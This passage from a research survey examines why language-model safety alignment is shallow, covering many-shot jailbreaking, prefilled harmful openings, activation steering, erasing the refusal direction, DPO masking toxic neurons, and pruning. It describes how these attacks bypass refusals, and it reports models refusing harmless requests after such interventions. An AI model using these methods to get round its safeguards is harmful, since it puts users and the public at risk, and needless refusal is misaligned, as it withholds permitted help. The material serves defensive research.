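A more direct test of the prior's role is to change it while leaving everything else alone. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, tried to do this with activation steering, which adds a fixed vector to a network's internal activations as it runs. They proposed that steering shifts the prior and that examples add evidence:

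log odds of the behavior = b + a × m + γ × n^s

Here *b* is the log odds of the prior, *m* is the strength of the steering and *a* is its effect per unit. The last term is the evidence from *n* examples, scaled by γ. The exponent *s* is below 1, so each example counts for less than the one before.

Because each additional example provides less evidence, a low prior is more protective than it is under Arora and colleagues' law. If s were 0.5 and γ were 1, overcoming a prior of 1% would take about 21 examples, and overcoming a prior of one in a million would take about 191. That is about nine times as many, compared with about three times as many under their law.

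Bigelow and colleagues fitted the formula to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers to questions about five personas, three of them harmful. They then used it to predict the model's answers at steering strengths left out of the fit, and the predicted and actual probabilities had a correlation of 0.98. The correlation was 0.97 for the number of examples at which the persona became more likely than not. The model needed more examples to adopt a persona when steered away from it and fewer when steered toward it, so the starting odds do affect how many examples a given model needs.

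These forecasts still required many-shot data from the same model. A developer who measured only b would not know γ or s, and training might change those as well. Bigelow and colleagues also assume that the model gives the persona's answer exactly when it has inferred the persona, which is more reasonable for a yes-or-no question than for a long harmful answer. They tested two other models of similar size, from the Qwen and Gemma families, but report that steering had no clear effect on some models, such as Phi-4-mini. The experiment did not test whether alignment training shifts the odds in the same uniform way as a steering vector.

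### Training that flattens the curve

Later work contradicts Anil and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning leaves the slope unchanged. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 4,000 conversations. Some contained many bad examples followed by a proper reply, others were ordinary conversations, and a few were number sequences meant to preserve the model's ability to learn from examples.

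They tested the model on four datasets, two of them from sources not used in training. The tuning substantially flattened the slope on all four and often eliminated it. On one set of harmful requests with 48 bad examples in the prompt, the share of appropriate replies rose from about 55% to 98%. On prompts meant to draw insults, it rose from under 5% to at least 97%. At least in this small model, tuning against bad examples did not prevent learning in context. The tuned model did as well as the original on a number task that it could solve only by learning from examples, and it refused fewer harmless requests.

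Without examples in the prompt, the measured rates showed little of this difference. On the same harmful requests, one judge rated 92% of the original model's replies and 96% of the tuned model's as appropriate, and a second judge rated 95% and 98%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The test used only one answer to each of 100 requests, so it could have missed a large relative difference between small elicitation probabilities.

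The log probabilities address part of that objection. One version of the insult test assumed that the company hosting the model removes its official speaker labels from user input, so the examples had to use invented ones. In this test, the fitted starting value for the insulting answers was 0.37 on the paper's logarithmic scale both before and after tuning. The slope changed from −0.013, meaning that examples made insults more likely, to +0.005, meaning that examples made insults slightly less likely. After 48 examples, the original model replied appropriately in 27% or 46% of cases, depending on the judge, and the tuned model did so in at least 98%. The two models therefore responded very differently to examples, even though they assigned almost the same starting probability to the fixed bad answers.

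Ackerman and Panickssery attribute their success to including invented speaker labels in the training data. They report that without these labels, the tuned model did not generalize beyond its training set. The length of the training prompts may also explain some of the disagreement with Anil and colleagues, who trained on up to ten examples and tested on up to 30. Ackerman and Panickssery trained on prompts with as many as 49 harmful examples or 65 insults and tested on no more than 48, so they never tested their model on a longer pattern than the longest in its training data.

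The slope remained negative on one of the four datasets. Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that the tuned model would begin to fail there at around 256 examples, which would make the prompt about four times as long as their context limit of 8,192 tokens.

The researchers found another method remarkably effective at flattening the slope. It also trained the model to predict the bad replies inside the examples, which they hoped would help it better distinguish a fake assistant's words from its own. They did not pursue the method because they thought the risk of the model learning the bad behavior was too great. The result suggests that a model might get better at predicting bad text in a prompt without becoming more likely to imitate it. A simple mixture that treats all text alike does not allow this.

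### Defenses in the prompt

Developers can also change the prompt instead of the weights. Removing the official speaker labels prevented nearly all failures in three of Ackerman and Panickssery's four datasets, even without tuning. They suspect this was partly because such a small model struggled to understand the invented labels, so the protection might be weaker in larger models.

Anil and colleagues tested two additions to a prompt with 205 bad examples, which had succeeded 61% of the time on its own. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt reduced the success rate only to 54%, while placing written warnings before and after it reduced the rate to 2%. They did not test whether the warnings made the model less useful.

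*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds a single example of a refusal after the user's final request. The paper reports that this substantially reduced attack success on models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Bayesian law would not lead us to expect this, because if a refusal carried as much evidence as a bad example, one refusal would cancel only one bad example. Either a refusal counts for much more than a bad example, or text near the end of the prompt counts for much more than earlier text. The weak effect of refusals placed at the start suggests that position matters, although the two studies used different models and examples.

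Chen and colleagues explain their result by comparing many-shot prompting to temporary fine-tuning. They tracked the internal activations of Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B for a fixed harmful request as they added examples. With one example, the activations were close to those for other harmful requests. With two, four and eight, they moved progressively away, and with 16 they were on the side associated with harmless requests. On their account, a refusal pushes the activations strongly in the opposite direction because alignment training maps many harmful requests to a small, well-defined region of refusals.

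The gradual shift in activations is informative, but it doesn't distinguish fine-tuning from Bayesian inference, since a growing belief that the examples come from a badly behaved source could look the same inside the network. The mathematical argument is weaker. It assumes the equivalence it is meant to establish, because it defines the shifted activations as those that a small training step on the examples would produce. Its formula also divides the update by the number of examples, so the update would stay about the same size as similar examples accumulated, whereas the measured shift grows.

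### Long prompts without bad examples

In both the Bayesian and the fine-tuning accounts, the failure comes from what the examples show. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* that prompt length can matter more. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models on 50 clearly harmful requests, with prompts of up to 128,000 tokens. When they held length fixed and varied the number of examples, the success rate depended mostly on length.

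In most of the models, success peaked at around 500 to 1,000 tokens, fell as the prompt grew, and rose again near the maximum length. Neither the power law nor the Bayesian law can produce this dip, because in both, more examples of a behavior always make it more likely.

On the Llama models, harmless questions and answers worked at least as well as harmful ones. A Bayesian account could explain this, because a long series of answered questions is evidence for a source that never refuses. But meaningless filler text also worked about as well as harmful examples, and filler is not obviously evidence for anything. Kim and colleagues suggest that safety behavior becomes less consistent in long contexts.

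The prompts in these tests also began with an instruction encouraging the model to misbehave. When the instruction was safe, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. The early peak may therefore depend on the instruction, but the late rise does not. The experiments that support the Bayesian law and the flattened slope could not have detected this rise, because both Arora and colleagues and Ackerman and Panickssery used prompts of only about 8,000 tokens on Llama 3.1.

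## The first words of a response and the words that follow

Many-shot prompts and long filler text change what comes before the answer. The beginning of the answer matters too, because a model predicts each token from everything already written, including its own words. By the chain rule of probability, we can split a harmful answer into its opening and the rest:

P(harmful answer) = P(opening) × P(rest, given the opening)

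Suppose a model begins its answer by agreeing to a harmful request with a probability of 10⁻⁵, and harmful content follows that opening with a probability of 0.5. The probability of the full harmful answer is then 5 × 10⁻⁶, or one in 200,000. But if the answer already starts with that opening, the model produces the harmful content half the time.

A second model might give the opening a probability of 1% and the harmful content after it a probability of only 0.05%, or one in 2,000. The elicitation probability is again 5 × 10⁻⁶, so we can't use it to predict which of the two models would fail if something else supplied the first few words. Anyone who runs an open model can set the first words of its answer, and some commercial services have let developers do so.

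### How far into the answer alignment reaches

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that current aligned models resemble the first of these two. They call this shallow safety alignment, meaning that training has changed the model's probabilities mainly over the first few tokens of the answer.

To measure the depth, they had a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful requests. At every token of these answers, they computed the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of an aligned model and those of its base model. For both Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Well into a harmful answer, the aligned model predicted much the same text as the base model.

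They then had the aligned Llama model continue the harmful answers from different points. With no opening supplied, it almost never answered harmfully. It did so 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, 51.5% with ten, and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five tokens. The rate levelled off well below 100% because the model still abandoned the harmful answer fairly often, though a base model might sometimes do that too.

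The reverse test worked on models with no alignment training. The base version of Llama-2-7B answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but when its answers had to begin with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. For Gemma it fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Pretraining had already made both models unlikely to follow a refusal with help. Alignment training could therefore make a model look safe just by making it likely to start with those phrases, and the aligned Llama opened 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

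The pattern is similar in a newer model, Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that the divergence fell from about 1.8 at the start of the answer to about 0.5 later. After a four-token opening, the aligned model answered harmfully 47.5% of the time.

The remaining 0.5 may be a side effect of training the first tokens rather than a little deep alignment. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, explains that every position in the answer shares the same weights, so training that changes the first tokens also changes later ones, in ways that may have nothing to do with harm. Young recommends measuring how likely the model is to switch to refusing at several points in a harmful answer, as well as the divergence.

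### Training a model to turn back

Qi and colleagues tested whether alignment could extend beyond the first words of a response. They fine-tuned the aligned Llama model on 256 harmful requests, and in half of the training cases the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. To keep the model useful, they also trained it on ordinary requests paired with its own earlier replies.

After this training, the model answered harmfully only 2.8% of the time when given five harmful tokens and 4.5% when given 40. Its divergence from the base model rose at later tokens. On a test of general helpfulness, its win rate against an older model fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

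The retraining also reduced failures that don't begin with a supplied opening. When the researchers tried many sampling settings, the original model gave a harmful answer to 54.9% of the requests and the retrained model to 11.3%. Unusual settings make unlikely first tokens more common, so we'd expect this result if the second factor in the chain rule had fallen.

Extra safety training of any kind might have helped, but a later experiment argues against that explanation. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, trained three copies of the same Llama model further and tested each with 50 tokens of harmful text in its answer:

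| Further training | Harmful answers when the text came first | When it came partway through a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusals | 80.4% | 80.4% |
| Refusals after a harmful opening | 9.0% | 22.3% |
| Refusals after harmful text at any point | 11.0% | 3.4% |

More training on ordinary refusals left the model very vulnerable. Training on how to turn back from a harmful opening helped a great deal, but it helped less when the harmful text appeared elsewhere or the opening was longer. When the opening was 100 tokens long, twice the length used in training, the second model's failure rate rose from 9.0% to 20.9%. Lyu and colleagues conclude that depth is not a sufficient goal, because a model can start with a long refusal and still follow harmful text that appears after it.

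### Why training changes later tokens less

Qi and colleagues point out that the training data contain few answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. In SFT, people write the example answers, and nobody naturally writes one that begins to help with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, the model learns from its own answers, and once it nearly always opens with a refusal, it almost never produces a harmful opening that it could learn to recover from.

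The KL-penalty formula from the first section shows how much this matters. In the earlier example, refusal earns 5 more reward than compliance and λ is 0.5. If an answer that starts badly but ends in a refusal earns as much as an ordinary refusal, the formula multiplies the odds of switching to a refusal by exp(10), or about 22,000, at any point in the answer. A model that used to switch half the time would almost always do so, and ideal training would therefore produce deep alignment under this assumption.

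Real training gives a model little incentive to learn to turn back from a harmful opening. If the opening has a probability of 10⁻⁵, turning back every time would raise the average reward by at most 10⁻⁵ × 0.5 × 5, or 0.000025, which is too small to be detectable in any training run.

Young makes a stronger claim, that shallow alignment is the best solution to the standard objective and that better optimization can't deepen it. Young proves that the training signal at each token equals the covariance between the harm expected after that token and how the token's log probability changes with the weights. If the first k tokens settle whether the answer is harmful, later tokens don't change the expected harm, so the covariance is zero from then on. Young calls this k the harm horizon.

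The mathematics is sound, but the premise is stricter than the evidence supports. Even after 40 harmful tokens, the Llama model in Qi and colleagues' test avoided a harmful answer 43% of the time, so those tokens had not settled the outcome. Later tokens would still have provided a training signal if such answers had come up in training. The rarity of harmful openings seems a better explanation than a horizon beyond which there is nothing to learn.

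Young also works out what would happen if developers penalized the model for failing to turn back. Beyond the horizon, the ideal solution adds a fixed amount to the log odds of a recovering token, so the penalty works much less well where the base model would hardly ever turn back. If that amount is 5, a chance of 1% rises to about 60%, but a chance of one in a million rises only to about 0.015%.

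Rare openings can explain only part of the effect, because DPO trains on complete harmful answers even if the model would never write them. Lyu and colleagues attribute the rest to how predictable text becomes after the first few words. In SFT, the push on a correct token's logit is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. The push is 0.99 for a first refusing token with a probability of 1%, but only 0.01 for a later token with a probability of 99%. They prove that if the base model is nearly certain of every later token, neither SFT nor DPO changes its predictions much at those positions.

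In their measurements, though, the probability that the base models gave the next token rose sharply after the first few positions and then levelled off at only around 0.5. At that probability, the push is still half its maximum, and the bound in the proof is too loose to rule anything out. Predictability could slow learning at later tokens, but these figures don't explain why learning there would nearly stop.

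Bach and colleagues offer a third account, in which early tokens receive a stronger training signal because they influence everything after them. As evidence, they count base-favored tokens, to which the base model assigns a higher probability than the aligned model does. When they penalized these tokens during generation, harmful answers after a four-token opening fell from 47.5% to 0.2%, with little change on most tests of ability. This shows that pushing the model away from its base version can prevent the failure, but it is weaker evidence about the cause. Wherever two models differ, some tokens must be base-favored because probabilities sum to one. The count was also highest at the start of the answer, where, on this account, training should have been most complete.

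The training signal in preference data may also be uneven across a response. *Shallow Preference Signals*, by a separate group (Qi, Qiu and colleagues), reports that the differences between better and worse answers often lie in their early tokens. A model trained on such pairs could satisfy the objective without learning much about the later ones.

How far alignment extends into a response can change with the training method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested standard DPO and training in stages on each of three models. At positions 20 to 100 of unsafe answers, the average suppression of unsafe tokens was 3.3 on the paper's scale after standard DPO and 9.0 after staged training. The staged models also resisted harmful openings better. *ShallowDefend* (2026) trained a model to assess the conversation before deciding how to respond. The model diverged most from its unaligned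 version near that decision and less afterward, so the training moved the critical point without spreading alignment over the whole answer.

The network may even contain the information needed to stop a harmful answer partway through. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn at different points in an answer and examined the activations there. The further the answer had gone, the more clearly these activations separated harmful answers from harmless ones. The signal was much weaker at the answer's own tokens, which may be why it had so little effect on what the model wrote next.

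### Reasoning models

*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that reasoning models seldom change course, even though the long passage of working they write before the answer gives them many more chances to do so. In four open models, a simple classifier that used only the internal activations at the first token of the reasoning could predict whether the model would eventually refuse, with AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.95. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so comparing the probabilities of possible first words would be a poor guide to refusal in these models.

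Ri and colleagues also cut the reasoning off after its first 20% and sampled eight continuations from that point. In most cases, the eight continuations agreed on whether to refuse. The average variance was below 0.2 on a scale where an even split scores 1, which is what a constant 95-to-5 split would give. Turning reasoning on or off left the usual outcome unchanged for 70% to 97% of prompts, and reasoning did not reduce both harmful compliance and needless refusals in any model.

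Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, found a larger role for the reasoning. They generated five passages of reasoning for each of 1,946 prompts and five answers from each passage. Answers that shared a passage agreed with each other much more than answers that shared only a prompt, so the reasoning affected the answer.

The two results are compatible. Much of Ri and colleagues' accuracy could come from prompts that nearly always lead to refusal or nearly always lead to compliance, which a classifier can sort even if it can't predict the borderline ones. Yamaguchi and colleagues studied 32 prompts where the reasoning decided the outcome. In a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the first sentence often determined that outcome. On one request, two opening sentences with almost the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00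 out of 1. In GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI had trained to reason about safety policies, the outcome developed more gradually.

A bad start can therefore make the rest of a model's reasoning less safe, just as a complying opening can with an ordinary answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, gave several models the first 200 words of reasoning from a much less safe model. The share of safe answers fell from 72.2% to 35.1% in a 32-billion-parameter model and from 95.2% to 76.7% in Qwen3-4B, which came from a different training process.

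They then used reinforcement learning in which some answers began with flawed reasoning, so the model earned a high reward only by correcting it. Compared with the same training without the flawed starts, this improved safety by an average of 12.3% on direct harmful requests and by 21.0% on jailbreaks. The models also refused fewer harmless requests. Some of the direct requests came with flawed reasoning but none of the jailbreaks did, so the gain on jailbreaks is perhaps the best evidence that the ability to correct course partway through an answer matters even when nobody has tampered with it.

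It is less clear which mistakes models should practise on. *Self-ReSET* (2026) argues that models should learn to recover from their own errors, which change during training, and that a fixed set of bad openings misses many of these.

Some reasoning models seem to fail late, just before they answer. Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls off a Cliff*, trained a classifier to estimate from a model's activations how likely it was to refuse. In poorly aligned models, the estimate stayed high throughout the reasoning and dropped abruptly over the last few tokens before the answer. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop. But the classifier was trained on refusals of harmful requests and normal replies to ordinary ones, so it may partly detect a harmful subject rather than a coming refusal. If so, the high early estimates show only that the model's activations reflected the harmful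 subject. The drop still suggests that reasoning that looks safe at first doesn't guarantee a refusal.

### What first-token margins add

For models that answer directly, the first-token margin (the refusing token's lead in logits over the complying one) is a rough measure of the first factor in the chain rule. *Logit-Gap Steering* measured it on 520 harmful requests for small models from three families, before and after alignment. Exponentiating the median margins turns them into odds:

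| Model | Base margin | Odds | Aligned margin | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −3.8 | 45 to 1 for complying | 1.5 | 4.5 to 1 for refusing |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.8 | 2.2 to 1 for refusing | 12.7 | 330,000 to 1 for refusing |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2.4 | 11 to 1 for refusing | 14.8 | 2.7 million to 1 for refusing |

Alignment widened the margin on at least 97.5% of the requests in every family. When the aligned models chose the most likely token, they began with a recognized refusing word on 92% to 99% of requests, so their refusals usually start at the first token.

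At face value, the aligned Llama model's odds of refusing were about 73,000 times the aligned Qwen model's. Prompts found by search succeed more often as they close the margin between refusing and complying, yet they succeeded at similar rates on these two models. At least one of eight such prompts worked on 95.2% of requests to Qwen and 91.4% of requests to Llama.

One reason is that the margin on the original request doesn't measure how far another prompt can move it. The same prompt might shift one model's margin by 2 and another's by 13. The theorem about prompt length has the same limitation, since a small latent weight gives little protection if each sentence carries a lot of evidence.

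Margins are also hard to compare across models because they depend on which tokens the researchers count as refusing or complying, and different models split words into tokens differently. The paper advises against comparing margins naively across tokenizers. Another comparison in the paper, covering models of several sizes, ranks the families differently, with the largest margins in Qwen and the smallest in Llama. Both success rates were also close to 100%, so a wide margin had little room to show any benefit.

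The margin is more useful within one model, where it can show which requests are closest to getting a complying first word, or how much a round of training changed that word's likelihood. But after a complying opening, one version of a model might continue harmfully half the time and another version with the same margin 3% of the time. To measure this difference, a tester has to supply the opening and count how often each version goes back to refusing.

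## What preference training changes inside the model

Researchers have looked at what training does to the network because output probabilities don't explain why one version of a model is more likely than another to stop a harmful answer after its opening words. Training might remove a capability, so that the network can't write a competent harmful answer to any prompt. Or it might leave the capability intact and block the path that normally leads to it. Either change could leave the same probability of a harmful answer, but a blocked capability might return after a much smaller change to the prompt or the weights.

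Removal and suppression differ in degree, because a large network can relearn almost any behavior with enough training. The strictest test compares how quickly the network relearns the behavior with how quickly a network that never had it learns it. If the two take equally long, preference training left nothing behind that speeds relearning. Most studies rely on weaker evidence, such as finding traces of the behavior inside the network or restoring it with a small edit.

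### Activations, directions and probes

As a model reads a prompt, each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Each layer adds its results to a running total, the residual stream, and the model computes its logits from the final total.

A direction is a list of numbers with the same length as the list of activations. We measure how strongly the activations point along it by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the products, which is called the dot product. Cosine similarity compares two directions regardless of their size. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.

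A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something, such as whether a text is toxic, from a model's activations. An accurate probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it.

### Fine-tuning as a thin added layer

Early evidence for suppression came from networks whose abilities the researchers knew exactly. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023), Jain, Kirk and colleagues compiled programs directly into the weights of some small networks and trained others on artificial grammars. One task was to count how often one letter appeared in a string. They then fine-tuned the networks to count a different letter. In some of the training strings, the two counts differed by a fixed amount, so a network could get the right answer by counting the old letter and adding that amount.

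Jain and colleagues found that fine-tuning mostly made small additions to the model, which they call wrappers. Deleting a few weights or neurons often brought the old behavior back. Even when the behavior seemed to be gone, a probe could still read the old answer from the activations, and a little training on the original data restored the behavior. They found similar results in a language model trained on children's stories.

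These experiments used fine-tuning with a low learning rate, usually on tasks close to ones the network could already do. Later work on language models supports the finding that old capabilities tend to survive, but not the claim that the changes are always confined to a few weights.

### How DPO makes a model less toxic

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) traces the effects of DPO through GPT-2 medium, an early language model with 24 layers of 4,096 neurons each. Each neuron has two lists of weights, a key vector k and a value vector v. Its activation m depends on the dot product of k with the residual stream, and the neuron adds m × v to the residual stream.

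Every token also has a vector e, which the model uses to compute that token's logit. Ignoring the effects on later layers and the rescaling by softmax, a neuron multiplies the token's probability by this factor:

factor = exp(m × (e · v))

Suppose e · v is 2 for some insult. With an activation of 1.5, the neuron multiplies the insult's likelihood by exp(3), or about 20. If training lowers the activation to 0.1, the factor falls to exp(0.2), or about 1.2, even though the value vector hasn't changed.

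To find the neurons that promote toxic text, Lee and colleagues trained a probe on about 560,000 online comments that people had labeled as toxic or not. The probe was 94% accurate. They then picked the 128 neurons whose value vectors were most similar to the probe's direction. The tokens these vectors promoted most were largely profanities, insults and sexual terms.

An automated tool scored the toxicity of the model's responses to 1,199 prompts known to draw extremely toxic text, on a scale from 0 to 1. Subtracting just one of the vectors from the last layer's activations lowered the average score from 0.453 to 0.305, so these weights do seem to affect the output.

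The DPO training used generated pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences, with an ordinary continuation as the better answer and a toxic one as the worse. Training on about 6,000 pairs lowered the toxicity score to 0.208 but barely changed the weights. Every set of weights, including those of the toxic neurons, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its original version.

Training changed how strongly the toxic neurons responded. It shifted the residual stream away from the regions that activate them, through tiny changes to many neurons in earlier layers. Most of those neurons' value vectors moved in the opposite direction to the shift. They still contributed to it because GPT-2's neurons have slightly negative activations when they are inactive, which reverses the sign of what they add. For example, if 10,000 neurons each have an activation of −0.1 and a value vector that moves by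 −0.001 along some direction, together they shift the residual stream by +1 along that direction.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty explains why the changes were so small and widespread. Jain and colleagues, who fine-tuned without such a penalty, had found more localized changes.

Lee and colleagues amplified the inputs to seven of the toxic neurons in the trained model. The toxicity score rose to 0.458, about where it had been before DPO. They conclude that DPO bypassed the capability rather than removing it.

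This is good evidence that the toxic neurons still worked, but weaker evidence about models that rarely fail. A score of 0.208 on these prompts is still high. Amplifying an input also can't switch on a neuron whose input is negative, so the trained model must still have been activating some of these neurons weakly. A model with much lower residual probability might have no weak signal to amplify.

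### Which neurons do the work

The experiment with seven neurons shows that toxic neurons can restore toxicity, but not that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering their activations. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested this explanation on GPT-2 medium and three larger models in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*. In each original model, they changed only the 256 most toxic neurons, setting them to their average activations after DPO. If DPO worked mainly by lowering these activations, this change should have reproduced most of its effect.

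It reproduced 24% of the effect in GPT-2 medium, 17% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and 2% in Gemma-2-2B. DPO had changed activations across the whole network. After DPO, between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to the toxic direction and the rest contributed more, for a net reduction.

Yang and colleagues divided the neurons that contributed less into four groups by whether their value vectors pointed toward or away from the toxic direction and whether their activations started out positive or negative. Setting all four groups to their post-DPO activations lowered toxicity more than DPO itself in two models and almost as much in the other two. This is partly because the method selects the neurons that reduced toxicity and leaves out those that increased it. But the result still shows that many small changes can add up to the full effect without any large change to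 the most toxic neurons.

They infer that DPO only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so small disruptions anywhere in the network might bring them back. The claim that the masking is thin agrees with Lee and colleagues. The claim about disruptions is a conjecture, since the experiments measured how DPO lowered toxicity, not how easily random disturbances would raise it.

### The refusal direction

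Toxic text is a narrow case, and most safety training also teaches models to refuse. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied refusal in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between average activations on harmful and harmless instructions at different layers and token positions. Each difference was a candidate direction, and they chose the one with the strongest effect on refusal.

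Erasing this direction from the activations made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. For example, one model refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

The results on HarmBench requests allow a rough comparison with residual probability. The table gives the share of requests that drew harmful answers:

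| Model | Direct requests | Without the direction | Without the direction or a system prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 0.0% | 22.6% | 79.9% |
| Llama-2 70B | 0.0% | 4.4% | 62.9% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 79.2% | 74.8% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 78.0% | 79.2% |

With the default system prompts, compliance with direct requests correctly predicted which of the two model families would comply less after the intervention. The Llama models complied less both before and after it. Most of that difference disappeared when the researchers left out the system prompt, so the Llama models' low compliance didn't mean that they had lost the ability to answer.

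Later research has complicated the idea of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for 11 kinds of refusal and related behavior, such as declining dangerous requests, saying that a task is beyond the model's abilities, and asking for missing information. The directions typically had cosine similarities of only 0.4 to 0.6. Yet adding any of them had much the same effect, making the model refuse both harmful and harmless requests more often. The choice of direction mainly affected how the model phrased its refusal.

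Erasing the safety direction revealed more of a difference. Refusals on safety grounds collapsed, but the models still refused about 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities. Refusal therefore seems to have several components, even though one direction can control much of it.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two further complications. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (a different team from the one that studied rare undesirable outputs) found that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. A jailbreak can therefore suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful.

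All of this concerns the mechanism that stops a harmful answer. It doesn't reveal whether alignment also changes the mechanism that writes one.

### The weights behind harmful answers

Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for that second mechanism by deleting weights. They collected harmful answers from a jailbroken version of each model. To estimate how much deleting each weight would lower the log probability of those answers, they multiplied the weight by the slope of the loss with respect to it. They then set to zero the weights that most supported harmful answers, except those that were also important for ordinary instructions.

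The deleted weights made up about 0.0005% to 0.001% of each model, or at most about 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion. Deleting them changed most general abilities little, though the models became somewhat worse at following instructions. Deleting random weights of similar size from the same parts of the network had almost no effect on harmfulness or general ability. This is some evidence against the conjecture that small disruptions anywhere could bring harmful behavior back, at least for disruptions this small.

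To check whether the deletions had only strengthened refusal, Orgad and colleagues also tested models whose refusal they had disabled and whose answers began with harmful text. They scored answers from 0 to 1 for willingness and useful detail. On a held-out set of requests, deletion lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.67 to 0.35. The deleted weights matter even when the model can't refuse, but this model kept about half of its measured harmfulness. In the same test, the pruned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct scored 0.13 and the pruned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 0.46.

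Orgad and colleagues found that deleting weights chosen only from answers about malware also reduced hate speech and instructions for physical harm. They excluded examples that belonged to both the training and the test category, so shared examples can't explain this. The sets of weights for different kinds of harm also overlapped substantially with one another, but hardly at all with the weights for answering trivia questions.

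Nor could the method isolate just any ability. When they targeted factual knowledge instead, harmful answers and factual accuracy declined together.

The models could still recognize harmful requests and explain the dangers, although somewhat less well. On a five-point scale, the quality of their explanations fell from 4.6 to about 4.2 for Llama and from 5.0 to 3.9 for the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Both models first needed a neutral or helpful opening to get past their refusals. The deletions also affected harmless subjects close to ones that models learn to refuse. Llama refused 70.1% of ordinary personal finance questions, up from 2.3%.

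### Base and aligned models compared

If alignment changed only the first few words of an answer, the weights behind harmful content should be equally hard to isolate before and after it. Orgad and colleagues tested this by deleting different numbers of weights and recording the largest reduction in harmfulness that cost no more than five percentage points of accuracy on trivia questions. The answers in this test began with harmful text:

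| Model | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.5% | 92.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.5% | 96.3% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 93.4% | 94.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 65.5% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 37.1% | 99.1% |

Llama and OLMo show a large difference between base and aligned models, but the Qwen base models are already almost as separable as their aligned versions. Orgad and colleagues think this is because Qwen's pretraining data included examples of refusal, since the base models already refused some requests. That is plausible, but it means only some model families provide a clean comparison.

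OLMo's developers released checkpoints from each stage of its training, so we can see more closely when the change happens. Orgad and colleagues disabled refusal, supplied a harmful opening, and allowed deletion to lower trivia accuracy by up to ten points. Under these conditions, deletion reduced harmfulness by only 38.5% in the checkpoint after SFT, compared with 94.1% after DPO and 95.6% after the final reinforcement learning. SFT seems to have added a tendency to refuse, while something at the DPO stage also reorganized how the model produces harmful content.

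Before any deletion, the three checkpoints had scored 0.60, 0.64 and 0.62 in this test, so a tester who looked only at their answers under attack would have seen almost no difference between them.

A serious objection to the view that alignment is only a surface change is that a network can reach similar predictions in different ways. Qi and colleagues found that an aligned model's predictions differ from its base model's mainly over the first few tokens, but the later tokens of a harmful answer could have much the same probabilities as before alignment while depending on a smaller and more separate set of weights.

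The reorganization would help a developer delete the relevant weights, but it is not evidence that alignment removes the capability. In this test, OLMo was no less harmful under attack after DPO than after SFT.

The cause of the change is also uncertain. DPO came after SFT in OLMo's training, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of simply training longer. Orgad and colleagues acknowledge that they would need a controlled experiment to settle this. Results from Mistral's instruction-tuned version, which had no explicit safety training, suggest that learning to follow instructions is not enough to produce the change. With refusal disabled, deletion reduced Mistral's harmfulness by only 12.2%, compared with 82.3% for Llama, and lowered Mistral's performance by up to five points.

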